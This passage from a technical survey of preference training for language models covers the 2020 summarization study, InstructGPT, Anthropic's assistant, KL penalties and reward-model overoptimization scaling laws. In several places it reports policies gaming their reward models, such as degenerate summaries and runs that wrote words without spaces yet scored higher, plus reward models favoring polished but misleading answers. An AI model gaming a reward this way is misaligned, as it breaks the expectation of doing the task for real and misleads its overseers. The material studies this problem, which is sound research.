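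At small distances, the summaries improved roughly as the reward model predicted. At larger distances, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference leveled off and then fell. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimized summarization model produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and went on to insult an unspecified policy.

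OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human references. The reward model's predictions could plausibly fail around that point, because few of the summaries that labelers had compared would have scored much higher, so the model was extrapolating beyond it.

Because all these policies shared a reward model, the experiment isolates the effect of moving the policy further from its starting point. The same labels can produce a large gain, a small gain or a loss, depending on that distance. The researchers drew the curve with an earlier reward model than the one used for their main results, so the peak may be in a different place for the final models. Later work fitted formulas to curves of this shape, using an artificial judge instead of people.

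### Longer summaries explain part of the gain

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies drifted toward writing the longest summaries the 48-token limit allowed. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a model that predicted the labelers' choice from only the policy that wrote the summary and the summary's length relative to the reference. They then computed each policy's win rate at equal length. The 6.7B policy's win rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between that policy and the SFT model of the same size.

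This correction may remove too much. A reader can reasonably prefer a longer summary because it includes more of the post. If preference training taught the model to cover more of the important points, and that took more words, part of the "length effect" is a real improvement. On the other hand, this kind of fit assumes that length matters in the same way for every policy. Later studies of general assistants found cases where length explained far more.

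Transfer to news articles gives some evidence that the policy had learned more than patterns specific to Reddit. The researchers applied it to CNN and Daily Mail articles with no further training and had labelers rate the summaries from 1 to 7. At equal length, labelers rated the 6.7B policy's summaries higher than the human references. OpenAI did not call this human-level performance, because the references in both datasets were not the best summaries people could write. On Reddit posts, labelers gave the policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time but also found some inaccurate ones.

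### The untested alternative of better demonstrations

The SFT models in the study imitated summaries that Reddit users had casually written for their own posts. The preference-trained models started from the same summaries, but also learned from thousands of hours of judgments by trained, well-supervised contractors. The study was therefore partly comparing casual with careful human effort. A fairer baseline would have been an SFT model trained on summaries that the same contractors had written in the same number of hours. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not test this baseline, because of the cost. The result therefore shows that training on preferences improved on imitating the Reddit summaries, but not that comparing summaries was the best use of the labelers' time.

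Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to the missing test. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on up to 20,000 examples, and varied the mix from all demonstrations to all comparisons. For summarization, the demonstrations were Reddit users' summaries and the comparisons came from the 2020 study. They used DPO for the preference training.

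With fewer than 1,000 examples, training on demonstrations alone worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mixture contained a larger share of comparisons. On summarization, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Training on comparisons alone gave little or no improvement in smaller models, although larger models eventually learned to summarize this way.

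This supports the 2020 recipe of some imitation followed by many comparisons. It doesn't fully replace the missing baseline, because the demonstrations were still casual summaries by Reddit users. The main experiments also treated a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Writing a good summary probably takes longer than choosing between two, which would favor comparisons further, but a model might also learn more from a good summary than from a casual one.

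Banerjee and colleagues asked instead whether the 2020 human comparisons were worth their price. They trained three open models on either those comparisons or ones judged by a language model, using SFT on the chosen summaries and then DPO. They assumed that a human example cost $1.30 and a synthetic one about 2 cents. On summarization, the human data never matched the synthetic data. Llama 3.1 8B's best win rate against the reference summaries was 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with at most $1,000 of synthetic data. Training on a small amount of human data lowered Qwen2.5 7B's win rate from 41% to 20% after 230 examples, and the model needed about 6,000 examples to return to its starting level.

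The advantage of the synthetic data may come from better summaries to choose between, so it doesn't show that the machine judge was better than OpenAI's contractors. The synthetic summaries came from a far newer model than those of 2020, and both SFT and DPO teach a model to write like the chosen answers. Another language model also decided the win rates, though on the 50 test pairs it agreed with the two authors about as often as they agreed with each other. The 2020 study separated the effect of the judgments from the quality of the summaries more cleanly, because PPO used the comparisons only to score new summaries and never imitated the chosen ones.

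### An open reproduction

OpenAI released its data and a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but other groups had trouble repeating its results. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Hugging Face rebuilt the whole procedure with the open Pythia models at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It trained each size with four random seeds, which OpenAI could not afford to do with human judges. Hugging Face used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with those written by Reddit users.

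Bigger models did better at each stage. Reward-model accuracy was 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% at the three sizes, a gain of about 2.2 points per doubling of model size, close to OpenAI's 1.8. The best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of its comparisons, but the judge was different, so this isn't evidence that it outperformed OpenAI's policy, which won 70%. Because the policy and the reward model grew together, these results cannot show which of the two needed to be large.

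Training also sometimes failed with the smallest models. Two of the 1B runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, although they used the same labels and beta as the successful 1B runs and differed only in random seed. Both scored higher than the successful runs on the training objective, the penalized reward, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. At least one of the two policies had learned to run words together without spaces. A researcher who compared two labeling schemes with one run each could easily mistake such a failure for an effect of the labels.

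Hugging Face lists more than 20 details of implementation, several of which affect summary length or the KL measurement:

- Many programs fill out short texts in a batch with the same token that marks the end of a text. Training ignores the filler, so the model never learns to stop. Hugging Face used two separate tokens.
- The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end token, so an unfinished summary has no meaningful score. Such summaries received a fixed reward of −1, which also discouraged rambling.
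- Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the same text more or less probable from one moment to the next. Hugging Face disabled it, because otherwise the KL penalty would be unreliable.
- The value function started as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions were already informative.

Hugging Face also ran PPO with and without rescaling the rewards in each batch to a standard spread, a step used in the 2019 code. With rescaling, the policies wrote shorter summaries and won less often. At matched lengths, the two versions performed about the same, so rescaling had mainly changed how much the model wrote. The PPO models beat the SFT models at every summary length, so length alone did not explain the gain from preference training. Their win rate rose with length, however, and Hugging Face could not tell whether GPT-3.5 was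 biased toward long summaries or the long ones were better.

The reproduction also included DPO models trained on the same comparisons in the same order as the reward models. The rewards implied by the DPO models predicted the labelers' choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three sizes and with every seed.

Finally, Hugging Face checked whether each word the trained 1B models wrote was also the original Pythia model's first choice, given the preceding text. Most were, and the differences clustered at the beginning and end of the summary. Hugging Face concluded that the ability to summarize arguably comes mostly from pretraining. But the test supplies the trained model's preceding words, and a different opening can change everything after it. When it generated all the text itself, the original model gave advice to the gymnast's fellow Redditors, repeated itself and did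 not stop.

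## Two general assistants of 2022, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic extended preference training from summaries to almost any written request. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts from its customers, and Anthropic trained an assistant on conversations with hired workers. In both projects, preference training raised the judges' ratings more than a large increase in model size did. But the companies chose their labelers differently, used reward models of different sizes and set very different KL penalties, so comparing the projects helps show which of these choices the gain depends on.

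### How a 1.3B model beat GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so before dropping ties they had at least about 200,000 comparisons, roughly three times as many as in 2020. Many pairs from the same prompt share answers, however, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

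Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. The large model often simply didn't attempt the task. Asked to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list, it supplied the next step of the recipe: "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes." Asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. More parameters don't fix this, because a larger model may just continue the text more fluently. (The 175B InstructGPT did write the shopping list, though it too began with the baking instruction.)

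The test prompts somewhat favored InstructGPT because they came from customers who were trying out its earlier versions and therefore wrote direct instructions. But the researchers also tested the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results didn't change much.

The researchers trained policies of all three sizes with the same 6B reward model and a 6B value function, so the 1.3B policy had a reward model more than four times its size. The result therefore shows that a small policy can produce outputs that labelers like, but not how small the reward model can be. The reward model does not seem to have needed to be as large as the biggest policy. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models led to policies as strong as those trained with 175B reward models, which were less stable in training.

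Preference training was also cheap. Training the 175B InstructGPT with PPO took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

### The gain at each stage

The table gives the published win rates for 175B models. "InstructGPT" means the final version, whose PPO training also included ordinary pretraining text. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on each for comparison.

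| 175B model | Wins against the SFT model | InstructGPT's wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 27% ± 2 | 79% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 30% ± 2 | 78% ± 4 |
| SFT model | | 73% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT | 73% ± 2 | |

Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the prompt, then the SFT model, and the PPO models highest. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and the best one they found cut InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 from 85% to 71%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that reduces InstructGPT's lead from 1.7 points of reward to 0.9, so the prompt closed about half of the gap without any training.

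PPO's own share is harder to estimate, but it seems to be roughly half of the total gain, with imitation contributing the rest. InstructGPT led the SFT model by 1.0 point and GPT-3 by 1.7, which would put PPO's share at about 60%. But these leads don't add up as the Bradley-Terry curve requires. The SFT model led the FLAN-tuned model by 0.86 points, so InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN-tuned model 87% of the time, but it won only 78%. The labelers also rated the FLAN-tuned model above plain GPT-3, which suggests that the SFT model led GPT-3 by more than 0.86 points. If so, PPO's share is at most 54%.

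Adding pretraining text to PPO made little difference to labelers' preferences. On prompts written for GPT-3, it slightly lowered the ratings of the larger models.

The split is different for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 175B GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time. The figure was 27% for the SFT model, 75% for PPO alone, and 69% for PPO with pretraining text, so nearly all the improvement came with PPO. The gain was smaller when the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The four figures were then 23%, 26%, 38% and 49%.

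The move from SFT to PPO also involved more than replacing demonstrations with comparisons. Only 11% of the SFT prompts came from customers, whereas all the PPO and test prompts did, so PPO trained the policy on far more requests like those in the test. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens on contractor-written prompts. In a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or degenerate answers. If labelers disliked short answers, some of PPO's advantage may come from length, which the win rates don't correct for.

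The FLAN and T0 results give more evidence that the choice of prompts matters. Each of those models was trained on about 900,000 examples, roughly 70 times the number of SFT demonstrations, and still lost to the SFT model more than two-thirds of the time. More training on FLAN was unlikely to help, since its reward model scores had stopped rising after 400,000 examples. The researchers pointed out that public collections are weighted toward tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

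### Labelers who had not trained the model

OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test that checked whether they could spot sensitive content, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they handled delicate requests. The contractors who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who weren't screened and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening may have helped in other ways, but it evidently wasn't necessary for high agreement.

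The second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This partly answers the worry, raised in 2019, about having the same people train and judge a model. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. Learning the quirks of particular labelers therefore added only about 3 points of accuracy.

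The labelers' priorities also changed, from helpfulness during training to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, and they still preferred InstructGPT. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These checks make it unlikely that the gain came only from fitting a few people's tastes, but they can't rule out a taste that both groups of labelers shared, since both were hired through the same channels.

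### Pretraining text prevented losses that the KL penalty did not

PPO made the models worse at some standard benchmarks. The table gives the 175B models' scores when each prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
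|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues produced the last column by alternating between two kinds of update. One raised the penalized reward on customers' prompts, and the other raised the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. Adding the pretraining text reversed most of the losses, but the DROP score without worked examples in the prompt still fell from 27.5 to 15.2.

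The researchers tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, a stronger KL penalty. They removed the pretraining text and raised the KL coefficient as far as 2.0, 100 times their usual setting. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Measuring the KL from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

The likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the answers the policy writes during training. A policy can stay close to the reference model on requests for poems and emails while its handling of reading-comprehension passages changes, and the penalty won't register the change. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material. In addition, a penalty measured from the SFT model can't restore what SFT has already lost. At 1.3B, the SQuADv2 score was 58.9 for GPT-3, 46.6 for the SFT model and 48.1 after PPO, so the loss seems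 to have arrived with the demonstrations. (PPO actually started from a slightly different SFT model, which had seen some pretraining text, so this is not an exact accounting.)

The KL penalty still mattered for the quality of the answers. Even with pretraining text mixed into training, labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2. They gave the best ratings to models trained with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02.

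### Anthropic's seven model sizes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. They picked the better answer in conversations where they asked for help, and the more harmful answer in conversations where they tried to provoke harmful behavior. Anthropic trained its reference model to behave as if it were reading a long prompt with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, instead of using SFT on human demonstrations.

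The reward model's accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both the model's size and the amount of data. For helpfulness, with P parameters and D comparisons, the researchers fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

With natural logarithms, doubling the number of comparisons adds 1.0 percentage point to the reward model's accuracy, and doubling the model's size adds 0.5. In the 2020 summarization study, the gains were 1.1 and 1.8 points. Doubling the comparisons therefore helped about as much in both studies, but doubling the model's size helped less than a third as much in Anthropic's. When Anthropic trained its reward models on the 2020 summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters and fitted no simple formula. Whether extra money is better spent on labels or on a larger reward model therefore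 depends on the data.

Size mattered more for the side effects of training. Anthropic compared each model's average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and text completion before and after preference training. When the prompts contained no worked examples, scores fell for the small models and rose for the 13B and 52B ones. With worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before. Programming showed the same pattern. Anthropic gave models already tuned on Python the usual preference training, which contained almost no code. Afterward, the small models solved fewer programming problems and the large ones solved more.

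These results may overstate the importance of size, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. Nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52B models, so text written by a small policy was unlike the text its reward model had been trained to judge. They also found smaller models harder to train stably. Even so, crowdworkers' ratings improved for policies less than a fiftieth the size of the largest.

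OpenAI's results also show that fine-tuning can lower even a large model's benchmark scores. On HellaSwag without worked examples, the 175B GPT-3 fell from 78% to 75% after SFT and 74% after PPO, whereas Anthropic's 52B model improved. Most of GPT-3's loss came with SFT, which Anthropic skipped, so training on demonstrations may explain part of the difference. Nobody has tested this by adding the same demonstrations to Anthropic's procedure.

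Anthropic also tested the effect of reward model size separately from policy size. It trained one set of policies of different sizes with a 52B reward model, and another set with reward models that matched each policy's size. A separate 52B reward model scored both sets, and the policies trained with smaller reward models eventually scored poorly. OpenAI had found a 6B reward model good enough for a 175B policy. Both findings could be true if reward models need a certain minimum size and gain little beyond it, although the scores in Anthropic's test came from another reward model rather than from people.

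### A controlled test of fresh comparisons

Anthropic expected its reward models to fail on very good answers, because their training data contained so few. To check, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. Crowdworkers' ratings also rose much less during training than the reward model predicted, though a good part of that gap arose because live conversations differed from the stored prompts used for the predictions.

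Anthropic's proposed remedy was to collect fresh comparisons. For about five weeks, it had crowdworkers compare responses from its newest policies, added their choices to the data, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch roughly once a week. Because preference training makes a model's answers less varied, Anthropic kept several versions in use at once. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones. But the new models were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the fresh labels.

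Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two 52B policies, both trained only for helpfulness:

- The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the starting model.
- The second learned from the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of three sources. These were the starting model, best-of-n sampling from that model (usually with n = 16), and the recently trained policies.

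The two policies shared all their training settings, but each had its own reward model, trained on its own set of comparisons. Crowdworkers compared versions of the two policies from different points in training and clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

This is much better evidence for fresh comparisons than the 2019 experiments provided, and it rules out the amount of data and the training settings as explanations. But Anthropic believed that its crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, so the later labels may have been more careful. The practice prompts also differed, because they came partly from each policy's own set of comparisons. Only a third of the mixture came from trained policies. Another third came from choosing among the starting model's own answers, which at n = 16 means a distance of only about 1.8 nats from that model. Much of the benefit may therefore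 come from comparing better answers, whichever process produced them.

Better answers are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on answers from the starting model, 70% on best-of-n answers and 67% on answers from trained policies. The most useful comparisons therefore had the least predictable labels, and a developer who judged batches of data by how consistent the labels looked would have ranked these three in the wrong order.

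### Labels that researchers often disagreed with

Anthropic's labels looked poor by the standards of the 2020 study. Researchers and crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in 2020 (0.26 and 0.54 after correcting for chance). Crowdworkers still strongly preferred the trained assistant to its starting model, and rated it about level with professional writers whom Anthropic had hired to compose ideal replies. This suggests that label quality, measured this way, was not the main source of the gain.

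The 63% may be a little too low. It comes from about 320 comparisons, on which the reward model also did several points worse than usual. Anthropic had also excluded from the training data every comparison in which the worker reported only the weakest preference.

One possible explanation is that the reward model averages out the workers' mistakes. If each worker independently picked the better answer 63% of the time, a majority of three would pick it 69% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 91%. A reward model gets a similar benefit from training on thousands of related pairs. On a test set of comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, the reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. Another group had reported an average of 75% for people on the same test.

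Averaging can't fully explain the result, however. If the disagreement were only random error by the crowdworkers, the reward model should have agreed with the researchers far more often than individual crowdworkers did, but it agreed only slightly more often. Either the researchers' own choices were inconsistent, or the crowdworkers shared preferences that the researchers didn't. There is some evidence of shared preferences. The crowdworkers often chose answers with web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. In its three most confident mistakes on the researchers' test, the reward model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

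The amount of data explains little of the gains. Anthropic's largest dataset had about 160,000 comparisons, two and a half times as many as in 2020, but by Anthropic's own formula the increase adds only about 1.4 points of accuracy.

Diversity may matter more than agreement, and Anthropic gave it priority. It chose crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their writing, checked their conversations instead of their choices, and hoped that a broad dataset would be as good value as a smaller, carefully checked one. The workers also wrote the prompts, so good workers improved the data even when their choices were noisy. However, about 20 people had produced 80% of the data when Anthropic first evaluated its workers. No experiment varied diversity while holding agreement fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

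Anthropic's weak KL penalty may also have helped. Noisy labels act like a stronger penalty, so a fall in agreement from 77% to 63% is roughly equivalent to doubling the penalty's coefficient, beta. Anthropic's penalty was so weak that doubling it would have made little difference.

These results show that a large gain is possible even when crowdworkers' agreement with researchers is low. Better labels might still have helped, but Anthropic never tested this by training a second assistant on more carefully checked comparisons. The same crowdworkers also did most of the judging, with no separate group like OpenAI's.

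### Reward and the square root of KL

Anthropic set the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.001. The KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A reward difference of 0.1 changes a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might not be needed at all, but OpenAI's labelers had disliked the models trained without a KL penalty. Both companies used rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a difference in units probably doesn't explain the conflicting findings. Anthropic capped answers at 128 tokens in most runs and OpenAI at about 1,000, and longer answers give a policy more room to drift. But the two procedures differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

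There was almost no KL penalty, so how far the policy moved from its starting point depended mainly on how long it trained. Anthropic found that reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, so four times the divergence went with about twice the gain in reward.

The researchers explained this by considering what happens when training moves the policy a small step of size s away from the reference model.

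1. The KL has its minimum, zero, at the starting point. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the step, so the KL is roughly proportional to s².
2. Nobody had optimized the reference model for this reward, so the starting point is not a maximum of the reward. The reward therefore changes in proportion to s.
3. If the reward gain grows with s and the KL grows with s², the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL.

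The three-answer example from section 1 behaves this way. At beta = 1 the gain is 0.65 with a KL of 0.32 nats, and at beta = 0.5 it is 1.06 with a KL of 0.92 nats. The gain divided by the square root of the KL is 1.14 in the first case and 1.11 in the second.

Anthropic also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on what training can achieve. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of this. If very high rewards are at least as rare among the reference model's answers as they would be under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

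gain in reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

No training algorithm can exceed this limit. With σ = 1, a policy can gain at most 1.4 points of reward at 1 nat and 2.8 at 4 nats. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) replaced the bound with an exact formula: the best possible gain equals beta times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the reference model to the optimal policy and one in the opposite direction. In the three-answer example at beta = 1, these are 0.33 and 0.32 nats, so the gain is 0.65. When the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the square-root law.

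They also measured how close real methods come to the limit, using a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n nearly reached it, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short. So a straight line in Anthropic's plot doesn't mean that PPO got as much reward as possible per nat.

When all the policies learned from the same reward model, the lines for different sizes were also roughly parallel. A larger policy started with a higher reward, and training added a similar amount per unit of distance at every size. This helps explain how a small trained model can overtake an untrained one a hundred times larger, which happens if training adds more reward than the increase in size does.

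### New skills or existing ones

Bai and colleagues asked whether preference training teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on a subset of what it already does. They suggested that the straight part of the curve might correspond to selecting among existing behaviors, and that a departure from it might indicate new ones. Later mathematics weakens this test. The small-step argument applies only near the starting point, but when rewards follow a bell curve, the optimal policy follows the square-root law at any distance, so the line can stay straight even when behavior changes a great deal.

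Other results favor selection. Earlier in the project, Anthropic had crowdworkers rate best-of-n answers from the starting model, and ratings rose steadily up to n = 64. From a rough comparison, Anthropic judged its final trained models to be about as good as best-of-64 or better. Choosing among answers the starting model could already give may therefore account for much of the improvement. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it involved code. GPT-3 could also do these tasks, but it needed more careful prompting.

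In the programming tests, the trained 52B model was still ahead of the untrained one when each had 100 attempts at a problem. If training only narrowed a model's output, its advantage should shrink with more attempts, because the untrained model's greater variety would give it more chances to find a correct answer. The lead is weak evidence that training added a new ability, though, because Anthropic got a slightly larger improvement by giving the untrained model a prompt with a few example conversations, including some code. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the untrained model must already have had most of the ability that the test measured.

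## The 2022 experiment with an artificial judge

The studies with human judges could vary only a few factors, because every extra training run needed another round of labeling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they used PPO or best-of-n to optimize answers for a proxy's score and measured the results with the gold model.

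The researchers used the gold model to make 100,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 of them to test the proxies. In most runs, the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning on InstructGPT's demonstrations. The researchers set its average starting reward to 0 and rescaled the gold scores so that a gain of 1 equals one standard deviation.

Human labels don't allow this kind of experiment. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to plot quality against distance in 2020, but only for a single reward model, and a study of several factors needs dozens of such curves. Labelers also change, as Anthropic suspected its crowdworkers had. The gold model always gives the same score to the same answer, so if two runs differ in only one setting, any difference in the result comes from that setting or from chance in training. It can also score far more answers than people can. In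 the largest test, the researchers sampled up to 60,000 answers to a prompt.

### Two laws for the rise and fall of true reward

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R followed a different formula for each way of optimizing the proxy:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the reward grows, and b sets how quickly the growth wears off. With b at zero, both formulas reduce to the straight line that Anthropic had seen in its learned rewards. The researchers chose these formulas because they fit well and did not derive them from a theory. The second can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which the researchers settled on using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted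 the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b · d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, where the reward is b · d. The table gives the results for some invented coefficients.

| | a | b | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
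|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats (n ≈ 150) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |

Reducing b by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter for best-of-n and by about a third for reinforcement learning, and both peaks come later. The difference matters even more to a developer who optimizes past the peak. At 9 nats, best-of-n has fallen back to 0.75 with b = 0.25 but is still at 1.20 with b = 0.20.

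KL is useful for measuring how much a single method has optimized the policy, but poor for comparing different methods. PPO moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also over-optimized more slowly per nat. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, with PPO reaching a somewhat higher peak.

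### Larger reward models and more comparisons

When the researchers held the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed, larger proxies led to higher peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fit every proxy, and only *b* fell as the proxies grew, so a larger proxy left the early gains about the same and postponed the decline.

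If a reward model's size mostly affects b, a small one will look adequate until the policy has moved far from its starting point. This may explain why a 6B reward model was good enough for OpenAI's 175B policy, while Anthropic's smaller reward models eventually led to poor scores.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. To check whether the proxies just needed more updates, Gao and colleagues trained some for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of updates. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on unseen comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 to 0.655. The extra comparisons also improved the gold reward substantially,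 while the extra passes didn't improve it at all. The researchers chose a range in which performance rises sharply, so more data may help less outside that range.

The threshold may be specific to this experiment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. One smooth curve fit the whole range. The peak gold reward grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, the plain logarithm fit almost as well.

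They explain this by treating optimization as a search for the best item in a list. Someone who knows the exact ranking of m answers can do no better than pick the top one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. In this model, the distance worth moving grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the labels justifies moving only about 0.7 nats further. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show whether the rule holds when PPO trains a policy.

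Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would resist over-optimization equally well, whatever their size or amount of data, and found weak evidence for it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and confirmed the effects of proxy size and data. But among five reward models that differed only in random seed, the one with the highest loss didn't over-optimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. This is a reason to doubt Gao and colleagues' hypothesis, and it means a developer can't rely on loss on unseen comparisons to choose the reward model most resistant to over-optimization.

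### Policy size

Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2B and 6B parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The comparison gave similar results with a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

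Newer experiments partly match the 2022 results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters on medical questions, with a weak language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. It reports that larger policies earned more reward from a separate reference panel, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

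*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) may conflict with the 2022 experiment in one of its two settings. Its policies, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, learned from a language model judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4B policy. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. These peaks are measured in training steps and the 2022 peaks in KL, so the results conflict only if the 8B policy also had a lower KL at its peak than the 4B policy.

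### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

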